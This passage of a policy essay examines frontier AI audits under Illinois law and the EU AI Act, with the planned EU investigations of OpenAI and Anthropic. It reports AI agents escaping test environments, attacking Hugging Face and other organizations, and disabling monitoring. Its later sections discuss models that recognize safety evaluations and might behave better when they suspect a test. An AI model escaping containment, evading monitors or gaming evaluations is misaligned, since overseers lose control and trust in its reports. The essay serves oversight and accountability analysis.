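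The auditor therefore checks mainly whether the developer kept its promises, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer plans to test every new model's knowledge of biological weapons and add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. A new model scores 55%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor has to confirm that the developer ran the test and followed its rule, but doesn't have to rerun the test or ask whether 60% is too high.

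The ban on misleading statements could make the audit more thorough, because an auditor can hardly judge whether a reassuring claim is misleading without looking at the results behind it. If a developer ran ten versions of a test and published only the most flattering result, an auditor with the full records should notice. An auditor could also determine whether OpenAI had assessed the risks for which the Midas Project found tiers missing.

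The required audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty is in a different section. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but defines incidents almost as narrowly as California does.

A developer must publish its risk summary before or when it releases a model, but it can release the model without waiting for the auditor, who may not examine the summary until months later.

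### Who chooses the auditor, and who sees the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did when their auditors were inventing readings. But the Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the findings. It also requires the auditor to have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models.

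Under these rules, a developer can still replace an auditor who reports bad news, which is the main problem. Illinois doesn't require developers to change auditors regularly, nor does it require anyone to repeat part of an auditor's work. The penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who writes a dishonest report risks little under the Act itself. It is unclear whether someone who owns shares in a developer may help audit it, because the ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organization, while the report only has to disclose the conflicts of the people involved.

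Auditors get more access than outsiders. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents it published with redactions. The developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises, without copying it or taking notes. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to compare documents and spot contradictions.

The finished report must describe any material departures from Section 10, explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials also get the redacted copy, but the developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

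The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. Violations include skipping the audit, breaking the safety plan and making misleading statements. Like California's fine, the penalty is too small to deter a leading developer, which would probably worry more about a published report that it had broken its promises.

### The case for and against the Illinois law

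State senator Edly-Allen, who supported the law, argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the state should set safeguards before a preventable catastrophe happens. Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but were unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill had broad support in the legislature, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

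One objection is that every new state law adds to what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork. The drafters tried to limit this by copying most of California's definitions, barring Illinois cities from regulating frontier models, and letting the state accept compliance with a federal standard that includes equivalent audits. Another state could accept the same audit report. The patchwork argument therefore seems stronger against small differences in reporting rules than against the audit itself.

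A more serious worry is that the audits will be shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal that recommended limits on auditors' shareholdings, warns that they could become a "checkbox exercise". A developer can also protect itself by writing a vague plan, as it can in California.

Even a limited audit could change how people write safety assessments. An employee who exaggerates a result now may expect that nobody outside the company will ever see the underlying data. From 2028, employees will know that an outside auditor may ask for it within about a year. That is much sooner than in a typical whistleblower case, and the auditor doesn't need a tip to start looking.

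### What European regulators can do

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It began enforcing the rules for them on August 2, 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including harm from cyberattacks and loss of control.

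The AI Office can first ask a company for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the office can test its model. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, also allows tests to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from the office's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers' programs use or through other technical means, including the source code.

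If testing raises a serious concern, the European Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores one of these requests risks a fine.

| | Illinois, from January 2028 | EU, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the check | The calendar, once a year | A decision by the AI Office |
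| Who does it | An auditor the developer hires | EU officials, or experts the Commission appoints |
| What they examine | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own plan | The model, to check compliance or investigate a risk |
| Effect on a release | None | None by default; the Commission can later ask for a restriction or recall |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

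The EU's fines are large enough to matter to a leading developer. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $1.2 billion, 400 times Illinois's higher limit. The developer in the earlier example could gain nearly $8 million by skipping a risk assessment and releasing a model a week early. The maximum EU fine would deter it if it thought the chance of paying was above about 0.7%. The actual fine might be much lower, because the Commission has to keep it in proportion to the offense.

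The EU can also punish misreporting directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Ignorance can be a defense under the False Claims Act, but it might not protect a developer that gave the AI Office a careless answer.

Refusing access is a separate offense, which may make companies quicker to cooperate. Before the AI Office had these powers, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed to share it only in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

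However, the Commission may struggle to get a dangerous model off the market, because it relies on fines to back up its request. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that fines are the most the AI Office can impose. He also said that the office can't restrict models, but the text of Article 93 contradicts this. A company could also comply only on paper. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a provider can announce that it has shut down one model and switched to another.

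### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers will probably concern the escapes of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission had already written to more than 30 AI companies about how they secure their models, monitor their use and let outsiders test them.

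By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The EU has not fined either company over the escapes.

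Both companies announced these escapes themselves, so the investigations might seem to punish openness, but keeping quiet has risks too. In May, OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the AI Act required. Developers will have little reason to report incidents if regulators treat unreported ones no more harshly than reported ones.

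### Does the law cover models still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to test its agents in isolation, but they reached the real world, so its tests don't fit neatly into either category.

The Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. It also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

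Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply before a company places a product on the market, because the AI Act is product law built around that moment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its test environment.

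Uuk's argument is persuasive for an agent that attacks another company, because lawmakers excluded real-world testing to protect people outside the laboratory. The Commission's broad reading is harder to defend for a research model that stays in the laboratory and never goes on sale. If courts reject that reading, a developer could avoid the AI Office's oversight by keeping its riskiest models for internal use. Illinois and California partly address this problem by requiring developers to summarize the risks from internal use, but neither state gives officials the power to test the models.

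The dispute also affects misreporting. Developers run many of their safety tests before release, and their public claims depend on the results. If the AI Office can ask only about models already on sale, it may struggle to find out which earlier tests a company left out of its report.

### What a full audit would involve

The most detailed plan for private audits of AI developers comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI.

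Under the plan, auditors would check a company's safety claims against evidence that outsiders can't see. Suppose a developer writes that it spent four weeks testing a model for cyberattack skills. Auditors could compare the dates with computing records, interview the testers, and find out whether managers had narrowed the tests to meet a launch date. They would also judge the company's practices against the law and industry standards, not just its own plan.

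Auditors would need to see the model's internal workings, how the company trained it and allocated computing power, and records of the company's decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive files on site, or an AI system could analyze files that the company can't share at all.

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much the auditors take on trust. At the first level, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine one system. At the second, which the paper recommends that leading developers aim for soon, they see more confidential information and look at the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, even a good audit might miss deliberate deception like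 Volkswagen's.

Illinois doesn't specify a level of scrutiny. A conscientious auditor could use the access the law requires to investigate the whole company, while a lenient one could count it as an audit to read the safety plan and check off each promise.

Examining the company as well as the model can reveal weaknesses that product tests miss. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this change of focus in an interview for Lawfare, a website on law and security. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would have missed them. An auditor who asked how the company isolated all its models might have found the weakness before the attack.

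There is some evidence that outside testing finds real problems. Government testers in Britain and the United States examined several models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then fixed. But the developers had agreed to those tests, so the results are little evidence of how well an audit deters a developer that wants to mislead its auditors.

### Cost and the supply of auditors

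Audits cost more when auditors check more of a developer's claims for themselves. A hypothetical team of 20 specialists, at $40,000 each per month, would cost $4.8 million over six months. That is about an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a quarter. It is also more than Illinois's maximum penalty for skipping an audit, so the fine alone would give a developer little reason to pay for a thorough one.

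Finding specialists to do the audits may be harder than paying them. Ten audits of this size each year would keep 100 specialists busy full time, and the developers want to hire many of the same people. Excluding everyone with a stake in a developer would shrink the pool further. Illinois allows about 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits, a short time to build a new profession.

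If demand for audits grows faster than the supply of qualified people, weak auditors will get work too. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, modeled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. The supervisor could withdraw accreditation from an auditor who did poor work. The Illinois law has no such penalty, though using it would also depend on somebody checking the auditors' results.

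Even where no law requires audits, business customers and insurers could insist on them before buying from a developer or insuring it, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. A customer who could lose money by trusting a false safety claim has a good reason to want a strict audit. But the developer would still choose the auditor unless the customer or insurer insisted on choosing one. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who want more accountability.

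### When the model recognizes the test

All these plans rely at least partly on testing how a model behaves. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in a safety evaluation. Anthropic had said in November that the model more often voiced suspicion of being tested than its other recent models did, and that this made its behavior in real use harder to predict.

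A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. This is hard to check if the model nearly always suspects a test, because testers normally compare cases where it suspects one with cases where it doesn't, and they have few of the latter.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 95% of tests, it will break the rule in only 0.5% of them, a twentieth of its rate in real use. In 200 tests, testers would expect to see one violation and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

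Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test only if it writes the suspicion down. A model that stops mentioning tests may still notice them. A developer that trained its model not to express suspicion could therefore make the test results look more trustworthy without making them so.

Brundage uses the term "Volkswagen problem" for the task of making safety evaluations deception-proof. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but there is no sign that Anthropic intended Mythos 5.2 to recognize tests. A model can learn to recognize tests because many of them look artificial, or because its training data describes how people test AI models.

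A model that behaves well only when tested looks the same to a tester whether the firm designed that behavior or it arose by accident. But the two cases call for different responses. If the firm designed it, investigators can look for evidence of the decision in the firm's messages, training data and rewards, and a penalty might deter other firms. If it arose by accident, the threat of a penalty won't help until the developer knows about the problem or has a reason to look for it.

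Once a model can recognize tests, what its developer reports matters more than how the model gained that ability. A company misleads readers if it publishes excellent test results without disclosing that it knows its model recognized most of the tests. The omission could break Illinois's ban on misleading statements, and an auditor who saw the full results could catch it. Anthropic disclosed the problem, so readers can discount its results. An auditor should ask every developer how often its model identified a situation as a possible test, and whether the developer had trained the model to stop saying so.

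Some training rewards could also unintentionally produce a Volkswagen-like result. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a known set of safety tests, the model may learn to recognize those tests rather than to behave safely elsewhere. Auditors would learn more from the developer's records of that process than from running the tests again, which is a strong argument for giving them access. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, but may need to keep doing so as models get better at spotting artificial ones.

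### Models that change faster than the audits

An audit can be out of date by the time it is published. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2028, hires its auditor in December, and publishes the report in April 2029. That is about 15 months after the release, when most customers have probably moved to newer models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

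Yearly audits are better suited to matters that may change little in a year, such as a company's chain of command, its rules for approving releases and its system for handling employees' warnings. Illinois's auditors will concentrate on whether developers follow their own procedures, so much of what they find, unlike a test result for one model, should stay relevant to later models.

For the faster-changing parts, the plan proposes extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of how the model behaves in use. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, approval of a model that couldn't browse the internet would end on the day the developer let it browse. Illinois requires none of these measures. The AI Office's powers don't follow a yearly schedule, so it could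 test a model after an important update. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needs more resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

Automatic monitoring could also help with evaluation awareness, since a model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test. But developers would normally run the monitoring system and hold its records. Since OpenAI's agents have disabled monitoring, auditors would need to check that the system was recording everything before they relied on it.
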